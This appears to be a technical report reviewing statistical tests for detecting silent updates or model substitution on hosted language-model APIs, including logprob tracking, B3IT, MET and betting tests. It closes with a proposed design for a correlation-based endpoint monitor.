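Most change detectors that researchers have tried on language models compare averages or the distributions of single features. A correlation test is therefore useful only if it finds updates that these detectors miss or finds them sooner.

### Comparing the text of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares completions from a trusted source with completions from an endpoint. The method (MET for short) needs only text. Its statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how much more alike completions are within each set than between the sets. The likeness of two completions is the number of positions at which they have the same token. With that definition,

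$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\sum_i\sum_v\bigl(P_i(v)-Q_i(v)\bigr)^2$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) and *Q<sub>i</sub>*(*v*) are the shares of completions with token *v* at position *i* (derived here from the paper's definition). Only the token frequencies at each position matter. Suppose every answer was AA or BB before an update, equally often, and AA, AB, BA and BB are equally common afterward. The MMD is then zero. The three researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate all distributions, but it worked well on common changes such as quantization and fine-tuning.

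Dima and colleagues compare one text feature at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They also mixed the outputs of two OpenAI models to simulate an update that happens while a user is collecting text. With 22,000 texts per set, a test on perplexity (how improbable each text is under the older model GPT-2) did not detect a 1% change in the mixture but detected changes of 4% and 5%. This is about what one would expect at that sample size. The gap between the two models' full distributions was 0.365, so a 1% change in the mixture produces a gap of about 0.004, and a significant result needs a gap of about 0.013 (calculated here).

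### Average log probabilities and the TinyChange benchmark

In their 2025 paper, Chauvin and colleagues proposed logprob tracking, which sends the letter "x" and requests one token of output with its logprobs. For each of the *m* tokens returned, it averages the logprob over the old responses and over the new ones. The statistic is the average absolute difference:

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

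The p-value comes from a permutation test, which shuffles the responses between the old and new groups.

TinyChange is a benchmark for comparing detectors. It makes 58 variants of an open model by fine-tuning it, removing weights or adding random noise to them. The comparison covered five models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each test compared ten outputs per prompt from the original with ten from a variant. The two rival detectors were MET and a test that tracked accuracy on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5.

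| Detector | AUC | 95% interval | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| MET | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two detectors overlap, so they differ most clearly in cost. Logprob tracking was also more sensitive to small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while MET did so only when half were removed. All three detectors were poor at detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does. After one step on the smallest model, the LoRA update was about 3,000 times smaller than the full fine-tuning update.

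These scores have two limits. TinyChange alters only weights, so it includes no edited system prompts, routing errors or changes of serving software. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, but a live monitor has to use a very strict one, because testing every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 440 false alarms a year.

### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues introduces B3IT, a test for endpoints that don't return logprobs. It looks for "border inputs", which are prompts on which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. At a low temperature, a tiny change in those scores has a large effect on the output. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one score by 0.05. That token's probability rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01 (calculated here).

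B3IT finds border inputs by repeating thousands of very short prompts at temperature zero and keeping those whose answers vary. The recommended setup takes 50 reference samples from each of five border inputs, then three new samples at every check. It then averages the differences in token frequencies. On nine models from TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best MET variant reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year.

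Border inputs are specific to a model, so a user may have to search for new ones after every update.

### Changes found on real endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues ran logprob tracking every hour on 189 endpoints for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
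| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

Many of these rates are based on very few events. For example, OpenAI's observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.43 a year (calculated here, at 95% confidence).

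Nobody had a list of the real changes, so Chauvin and colleagues chose a strict alarm rule. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that token probabilities typically changed by a factor of 2.7, so the rule misses subtle updates like those in TinyChange. The 12-standard-deviation threshold is less extreme than it sounds, because the standard deviation came from 100 hourly values that shared most of their responses and covered only about six days.

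xAI and Fireworks didn't reply to questions about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

For B3IT, the researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on up to 78% of them. They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change, or about 2.4 per endpoint-year (calculated here). That is nearly three times the rate from logprob tracking, but the endpoints and alarm rules differed. One of the eight matches a changelog entry from Together AI, which had redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, larger model. This is the best-documented detection, but it wasn't strictly a silent update because the company had announced the redirect publicly, as Chauvin points out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

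### Tests that accumulate evidence

Repeating an ordinary test every hour multiplies the false alarms. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. Both the old and the new model answer each prompt, and a scoring program rates the answers from 0 to 1, for toxicity for instance. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

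$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here *b* and *b′* are the two scores, *φ* is a small neural network trained on earlier answers, and *ε* is the largest change the user will tolerate. If the model hasn't changed by more than *ε*, the chance that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the user checks.

With *ε* set to zero, the test detected nearly 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B within 2,000 prompts, with false alarms below 5%. The method suits an auditor who wants to know whether two versions differ, but it is less suited to indefinite monitoring, because the bettor tends to lose money while nothing changes and has to win it back after an update. Page's CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) also uses a bettor that learns from past data,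 and looks for shifts that a person can interpret.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential monitor that runs on live endpoints. Every few hours, the monitor sends 800 short requests from a fixed list of prompts and converts the first token of each response to a vector. It compares these vectors with a baseline using the energy distance, which is zero only if two distributions match. A permutation test converts the distance to a p-value, and the monitor signals a change when the evidence accumulated from successive p-values passes a threshold.

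In trials on a local server, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and quantization at the first check. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. There were no false alarms, but the trials covered only five types of change. Every check reuses the same baseline, so a baseline that happens to be unrepresentative affects all the later p-values. The false-alarm guarantee may not hold in that case, depending on how the monitor combines the p-values, which Leshin and colleagues don't specify. In real use, the monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and the company gave unusually clear confirmation, saying that it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed.

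Chauvin and colleagues list CUSUM charts as a possible improvement to logprob tracking, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed models as the same problem Page studied. A CUSUM performed poorly in one trial on language model outputs, though that trial concerned gradual drift within long conversations. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B, so a threshold tuned on one model may be useless on another.

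### Tests for substituted models

Much of the work from 2026 is on detecting resellers that secretly serve a cheaper model than they advertise. These tests compare an endpoint's outputs with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model, but a user could instead compare them with the endpoint's earlier outputs.

Very simple questions are enough to tell different models apart. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colors. They ask five such questions 50 times each, run a chi-squared test on the answers to each question and combine the five p-values. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a similar comparison to the tools a model chooses.

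Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask models for random digits or strings and compute 179 features of each response. Some features measure how often one symbol follows another, so an ordinary average of them can track dependence within a response. When a reseller diverted 30% of requests to another model, their test detected it 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. The 85% figure excludes pairs of models that the test could barely distinguish.

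*API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect when a smaller share of requests is diverted to another model. It scores how improbable each response is under a local copy of the advertised model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the responses, and counts those that remain extreme. Its threshold allows for 16 to 19 legitimate ways of serving the model, including different temperatures and default system prompts. With 10% of 200 requests diverted, it had at least a 69% chance of detection in 13 of 16 settings, but no chance in one of the other three.

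Under the same calibration, MET never detected 10% substitution. Neither did the rank-based uniformity test (2025), which checks how an endpoint's answers rank under a local reference model (*DiFR*, 2025). So a detector's power depends heavily on which differences the user agrees to ignore. *API-TAIL* is designed to ignore some changes that count as silent updates in this report, such as a new default system prompt.

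### When correlations could add something

The next table shows how the main detectors would respond if an update changed only the relationship between features, as in the earlier example where long answers stopped containing lists.

| Detector | What it compares | Would it respond? |
|---|---|---|
| MET | Token frequencies at each position | Only if those frequencies change too |
| Logprob tracking | Average logprob of each first token | Only if an average changes too |
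| B3IT | First-token frequencies | Only if the first token changes too |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | Each text feature separately | No |
| Betting test | One score per answer | Only if the score reflects the relationship |

Dima and colleagues also tried a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on three features jointly, which can in principle respond to such a change. The table isn't strong evidence for correlation tests, because real updates rarely change only one thing. Fine-tuning or quantization affects most of a model's weights and will usually shift the first token's probabilities as well. The updates most likely to change only the correlations are edits to instructions that change which answers receive a certain format but not how many do.

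A shift in averages is no easier to detect than a change in correlations of the same size. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in one average takes about 63 outputs before the update and 63 after it, while detecting a rise from 0 to 0.5 in one correlation takes about 55 before and 55 after. Both figures were calculated for this report and assume Gaussian features, a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection.

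When all the averages and correlations change slightly, a test of correlations can need fewer outputs than a test of averages, because there are many more correlations than averages. *Simultaneous Detection and Localization of Mean and Covariance Changes in High Dimensions* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for the noise in a test of averages and a test of covariances. For 50 uncorrelated features, the formulas imply that detecting a rise of 0.1 in every correlation takes about a fifth as many outputs as detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in every average (calculated here).

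In practice, comparing averages works better than comparing correlations because an average can shift by any number of standard deviations, while a correlation can change by at most 2. For logprobs from a fixed prompt, halving the serving noise doubles the shift in the average, measured in standard deviations, but doesn't affect the size of a change in correlation. Detecting a shift of three standard deviations takes about four outputs from before the suspected update and four from after.

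Averages of logprobs also cost far less to collect than full answers. At the GPT-4.1 prices in the TinyChange comparison, one 300-token answer an hour would cost about $32 a year (calculated here), compared with $0.14 for logprob tracking. Averages are therefore the better starting point for a user with access to logprobs. Correlations make more sense on text-only endpoints where the user is already collecting full answers.

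A user can test for changes in averages and correlations together. One way is to add the product of each pair of standardized features to a test of averages as another feature. With 50 features, this adds 1,225 products, and a simple correction for the extra comparisons raises the number of outputs needed to detect a shift in one average by more than 40%. Cui and colleagues offer a combination that requires fewer additional outputs. They prove that, under certain conditions, their statistics for averages and covariances become independent in large samples, so Fisher's method can combine the p-values. Two p-values of 0.08, neither significant alone, give a combined value of 0.04. In their simulations, the combined test detected changes better than either test alone when both the averages and the covariances changed.

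### An experiment that would decide

Existing results can't show whether correlations are worth tracking, because the studies used different models, changes, thresholds and budgets. To find out, researchers would need to run every detector on the same endpoints with the same average run length and budget.

*Who Drifted* (2026) compared three detectors on identical streams of evaluation results. A common rolling test raised false alarms on 67% to 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, controlled false alarms but missed a subtle change. A betting test did best, with a false-alarm rate of 3% and detection rates of 83% to 100%.

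An experiment comparing these tests on silent updates could start from TinyChange, whose code is public, and add the kinds of change it lacks, such as edited system prompts, new serving software, faults that affect only some requests, and updates that the provider later reverses. It would need two comparisons. The first would apply tests of averages, single-feature distributions, energy distance and correlations to the same feature vectors, to isolate the effect of the statistic. The second would give each method its own prompts and the same yearly budget. On equal budgets, logprob tracking could take more than 200 samples for every long answer used in a correlation test.

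The experiment also needs a control in which only the relationships between features change. Shuffling each feature separately across a set of unchanged outputs provides this, because it removes the correlations but preserves each feature's distribution. A correlation test that can't detect this change can't be expected to detect real updates.

Checking the false-alarm rates would take most of the data. For an average run length of 10,000 outputs, a million unchanged outputs would contain about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the run length to within about 20% (calculated here). The thresholds should be tested on different models from those used to set them, because the conversation rules transferred so badly.

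The most informative test would add correlations to the best existing detector and measure the effect. The combined monitor would need higher thresholds to keep the same average run length between false alarms, and these would slow the existing detector's response to every update it already catches. Correlations are worth including only if they make up for that delay by catching some updates sooner or catching updates that the existing detector would miss.

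## Running the test on one hosted model

The monitor described here is a design exercise that nobody has run. It would collect one output an hour from one text-only endpoint. Figures without a named source were calculated for the exercise.

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A fixed panel of 40, with one drawn at random each hour |
| Features | 50 per answer, which makes 1,225 pairs |
| Reference data | 1,008 outputs, plus another 1,008 held back |
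| Window | The latest 168 outputs, or one week |
| Intended ARL | 8,760 outputs |
| Confirmation | 504 fresh outputs and 199 shuffles |

The user keeps the temperature and length limit fixed and drops any features that never vary or nearly duplicate others. They then collect six outputs an hour for two weeks, which costs about $7 at the GPT-4.1 prices used earlier. A random half of these outputs becomes the reference data. The user saves the other half for a second test after an alarm, because an unrepresentative reference can cause a false alarm, and retesting against the same data could repeat the mistake.

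Every hour, the monitor computes the sum and max statistics for the latest 24, 48, 72 and so on up to 168 outputs. These windows span whole days, so each comparison covers every hour of the day equally. The user sets the thresholds with artificial streams made of whole outputs drawn at random from the reference data. Using sign flips instead would give the wrong threshold when features correlate.

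For uncorrelated Gaussian features, the max statistic's threshold would be about 25. The scale factor for a full window is 168 × 1,008/1,176 = 144, so a single correlation would have to move by about 0.42 for the change alone to reach the threshold. Real features would probably need a higher threshold.

After an alarm, the user collects three outputs an hour for another week and compares them with the held-back half. The user then computes the combined statistic for the real grouping and for 199 random shuffles of outputs between the two groups. The alarm counts as confirmed only if the real grouping gives the highest value. If the endpoint hasn't changed and the outputs are independent, the chance of a wrong confirmation is at most 1 in 200.

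### From run length to calendar time

An ARL is measured in outputs, so the calendar time it covers depends on how often the user sends a request. These are the average times between false alarms at one output an hour, for a single endpoint and for the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tracked.

| ARL at each endpoint | One endpoint | 189 endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 7 months | 26 hours |
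| 8,760 | 1 year | 46 hours |
| 50,000 | 5.7 years | 11 days |
| 1,655,640 | 189 years | 1 year |

These are averages, and false alarms come at irregular times. With an ARL of 8,760, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% in the first month and 63% in the first year. Reducing the first-year chance to 5% would require an ARL of about 171,000.

Simulated thresholds are unreliable at these lengths because, as with sign flips, the simulated streams can't contain an output more extreme than those the user collected. A simulation long enough to estimate an ARL of 8,760 to within about 20% would use each of the 1,008 reference outputs about 870 times. If the endpoint garbles one reply in 5,000, the reference data have an 82% chance of containing no garbled reply. The real monitor would receive one or two garbled replies a year, and each could set off an alarm.

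An ARL of 1.66 million makes this much worse because the threshold then depends on far rarer events. Gao and colleagues published thresholds only for ARLs up to 50,000, about 33 times shorter. At an ARL of 1.66 million, their 1,000 trials of 1,000 observations each would contain fewer than one false alarm on average, even if the trials were independent.

### Many endpoints at once

*When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper on monitoring machine learning systems, warns that even small false-positive rates can add up to frequent alerts, which people learn to ignore. Raising every threshold would reduce false alerts, but it would also delay every real detection and rely on the least trustworthy part of the simulation.

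The confirmation test is a better way to control false alarms across many endpoints. With an ARL of 8,760 at each of 189 endpoints, the monitors would raise about 189 false alarms a year. Confirmation would let through at most 0.5% of them, or about one a year, and would add only about 6% to the yearly number of outputs. If the thresholds were wrong and false alarms were twice as common, about two a year would get through, which is still manageable.

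Confirmation can miss a real fault that ends before the fresh outputs arrive. A failed confirmation shows only that the test found no difference during the confirmation week, so the user should keep the outputs that caused the alarm. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) instead counted a change only if their statistic stayed below a set level for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This rule also excludes any fault that the provider fixes within four days.

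### Staged rollouts

Providers often send only a small share of requests to a new version at first, then raise the share if nothing goes wrong. During this rollout, a monitor on the endpoint receives a mixture of old and new outputs. If both versions have the same feature averages and spreads, each correlation moves by only a fraction of its full change, equal to the new version's share of requests.

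Anthropic's routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its worst. If an update reached only that share of requests, the squared signal would fall to 0.16², or about 2.6% of its full size. The delay formula divides the threshold by this signal, so the delay would grow about 39-fold. An update that moved one correlation by 0.6 would take about 69 outputs, or three days, to detect after a full rollout. If it reached only 16% of requests, the formula gives about 2,700 outputs, or nearly four months.

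The monitor in this exercise would probably never detect that change at a 16% rollout. Its window is too short, and even with an unlimited window, the 1,008 reference outputs would limit the expected signal to about 9, below the threshold of 25. The sum statistic has a better chance of detecting a change that moves many correlations. If all 1,225 moved by 0.2 at full rollout, a 16% rollout would add about 180 to the sum in a full window. For uncorrelated Gaussian features, the standard deviation of the noise is about 50, so the monitor could detect the change in about a week.

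If the two versions have different averages, however, a partial rollout creates temporary correlations between unrelated features, just as a window that straddles an update does. A correlation monitor could raise an alarm midway through the rollout and detect nothing a few weeks later, so the user should track averages as well.

Routing may not be random either. Miao and colleagues point out that a reseller's routing can depend on the prompt, the service tier or the load. If a provider keeps each account on one version, a user may get the whole change at once or none of it, so two users can correctly report different results.

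Where the new version is also available under its own name, their method can estimate the share of requests that reach it. It models the answers as

$$P_{\text{endpoint}}=(1-\pi)P_{\text{old}}+\pi P_{\text{new}}$$

and finds the share *π* that best explains them. In simulations built from stored answers, the estimates became more accurate as the number of queries grew. The model assumes that the share is the same for every request, so it suits a random rollout better than a reseller that recognizes test prompts.

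### When the reference already mixes two versions

A rollout may already be under way while the user collects reference data. If 16% of the reference outputs come from the new version, completing the rollout moves the correlations by only 84% of the full change, which leaves 71% of the squared signal. If half come from the new version, only a quarter of the squared signal is left.

Comparing the first week of the reference with the second can reveal whether one version's share of the outputs is growing. If the outputs come from a steady mixture of two versions, the comparison will miss it, because both weeks have the same distribution. A later change in the mixture would then set off an alarm even if neither version had changed.

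Some endpoints return identifiers that help users track changes. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time and offers a system_fingerprint field for this purpose. A user who stores these identifiers can separate the reference outputs by build. But an identifier covers only what the provider chooses to include, so an unchanged identifier doesn't prove that the endpoint is unchanged.

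### Daily cycles in load

Outputs could change at busy hours, for example if a provider sends some requests to a smaller or quantized model. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily and weekly cycles in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. They asked it the same physics question ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025, and graded the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to regular cycles, with a difference of 0.14 in score between the highest and lowest points.

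I find this suggestive but not conclusive. They found no peak at 24 hours. They explain this by a daily rhythm that varies over the week, which should produce peaks at about 21 and 28 hours, but the observed peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9. The amplitudes they list also imply that cycles account for only about 10% of the variance, because the variance of a sine wave is half its squared amplitude. They had no measurements of server load.

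Other evidence is mixed. In a five-day test of GPT-4.1, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found faster responses at the weekend but fairly stable average performance. Chauvin and colleagues flagged no change in the same GPT-4o snapshot between June and December 2025. But each window they compared covered 24 hourly responses, so a daily cycle would have averaged out.

Averaging ten answers removes most of the random variation, so even if the 20% figure is right, the cycle would account for only about 2% of the variance in single answers. Two features that both followed the cycle would gain a correlation of about 0.02, which matters little for one pair. If all 1,225 pairs gained that much, the sum statistic could rise by about 70, which is enough to matter. The cycle's contribution cancels when the reference and the window both cover whole weeks, but the monitor's shorter stretches can still pick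 up differences between weekdays and weekends.

### Routing between hardware types

Large providers run the same model on several kinds of chip. Claude, for instance, runs on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ (2025). These chips round numbers differently, which causes some of the serving noise described earlier.

The effects are largest at temperature zero, where rounding is the main source of variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues that varied the type and number of chips and the batch size. Across 12 setups, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems differed by up to 9%, and answer length differed by up to 9,000 tokens. For reasoning models, the answers to essentially every problem diverged within about the first 100 tokens.

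A user who monitors features of the text should therefore sample at an ordinary temperature. The randomness of sampling then far outweighs the rounding errors, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so moving requests between chips should have little effect unless one type of chip changes the probabilities systematically.

Log probabilities offer less protection. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on several types of chip and found that token probabilities fluctuated by similar amounts in all of them. The fluctuations were much smaller for probabilities near 0 or 1 than for those between 0.1 and 0.9. But a tiny change in a probability near 0 can change its logarithm a lot, so the logprobs of unlikely tokens aren't necessarily stable. The amount of noise also depends on the chip. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in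 LLM Inference* (2025) found slightly more variation in the top token's probability on Nvidia's A100 than on its L40S.

A permanent move to new hardware counts as a silent update, so an alarm would be correct. Requests that switch back and forth between chip types are more of a nuisance because they can cause repeated alarms. The user can record the response time of every request as a rough indicator of load and hardware. If a difference disappears when the user compares only outputs with similar response times, changing load or routing is a likely explanation.

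### What an alarm establishes

A confirmed alarm is strong evidence that the distribution of outputs on this panel has changed. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be new weights, an edited system prompt, quantization or different hardware. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test of resellers also can't distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other changes to the serving system. Their test also rejected some endpoints that served the right model with altered settings.

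An alarm does not mean that the model has become worse. A correlation between an answer's length and its use of lists can disappear because answers have become clearer, or because the model has stopped following instructions.

### Finding the cause

The confirmation data can show which pairs of features changed. Gao and colleagues suggest ranking the pairs by absolute difference and keeping those above a cutoff such as the average. The average is far too low, because noise alone would put about 520 of the 1,225 pairs above it even if hardly any had changed. A stricter rule is to record the largest scaled difference in each shuffle and keep only the pairs whose scaled differences exceed 95% of those maximums.

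The remaining pairs can suggest what the provider changed. If they all involve lists and headings, the provider may have edited a formatting instruction. Changes across most features suggest a new model, but fine-tuning could produce either pattern.

The raw outputs sometimes contain more specific evidence. Chauvin and colleagues found that the tokens returned by one endpoint run by the provider Chutes had changed while their probabilities stayed the same. They concluded that the provider had probably made a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. Two of their 37 suspected changes appeared on both the free and paid endpoints for the same model, which suggests a shared cause.

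The user should then check the change logs of the provider and of other providers. In the 2026 study, the model DeepSeek-V3-0324 appeared to change at both Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Neither change matched a known announcement by those companies, but a third provider, Together AI, had announced in January that it was redirecting requests for the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud may have made a similar swap.

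One alarm can also have several causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes caused the complaints, each affecting a different part of the traffic on its own schedule. Users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the tool and which features they used. A monitor that compared the period before all three changes with the period after them would have mixed their effects.

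### Checking quality and starting again

To learn whether the model has become worse, the user has to grade its answers on tasks that matter to them. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75% takes about 1,090 answers from each version, with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. The old version may no longer be available after an update, so the user should collect its answers to these tasks along with the reference data.

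A public service already monitors quality in this way. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes regular tests of 25 hosted models on coding, reasoning and tool use, with a separate Page–Hinkley detector for each model in each subject. Each detector needs ten days of scores before it can raise an alarm. It responds only to falling scores, so it would miss an update that improved the model or changed its style. On November 8, 2026, none of the 75 detectors showed a decline.

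Once the user has confirmed an update, the old reference no longer describes the endpoint, and they need another two weeks of outputs for a new one. They should wait until outputs from successive weeks look alike, because a reference collected during a rollout would mix the two versions. The old reference is still worth keeping, because if new outputs begin to match it again, the provider has probably reversed the update.
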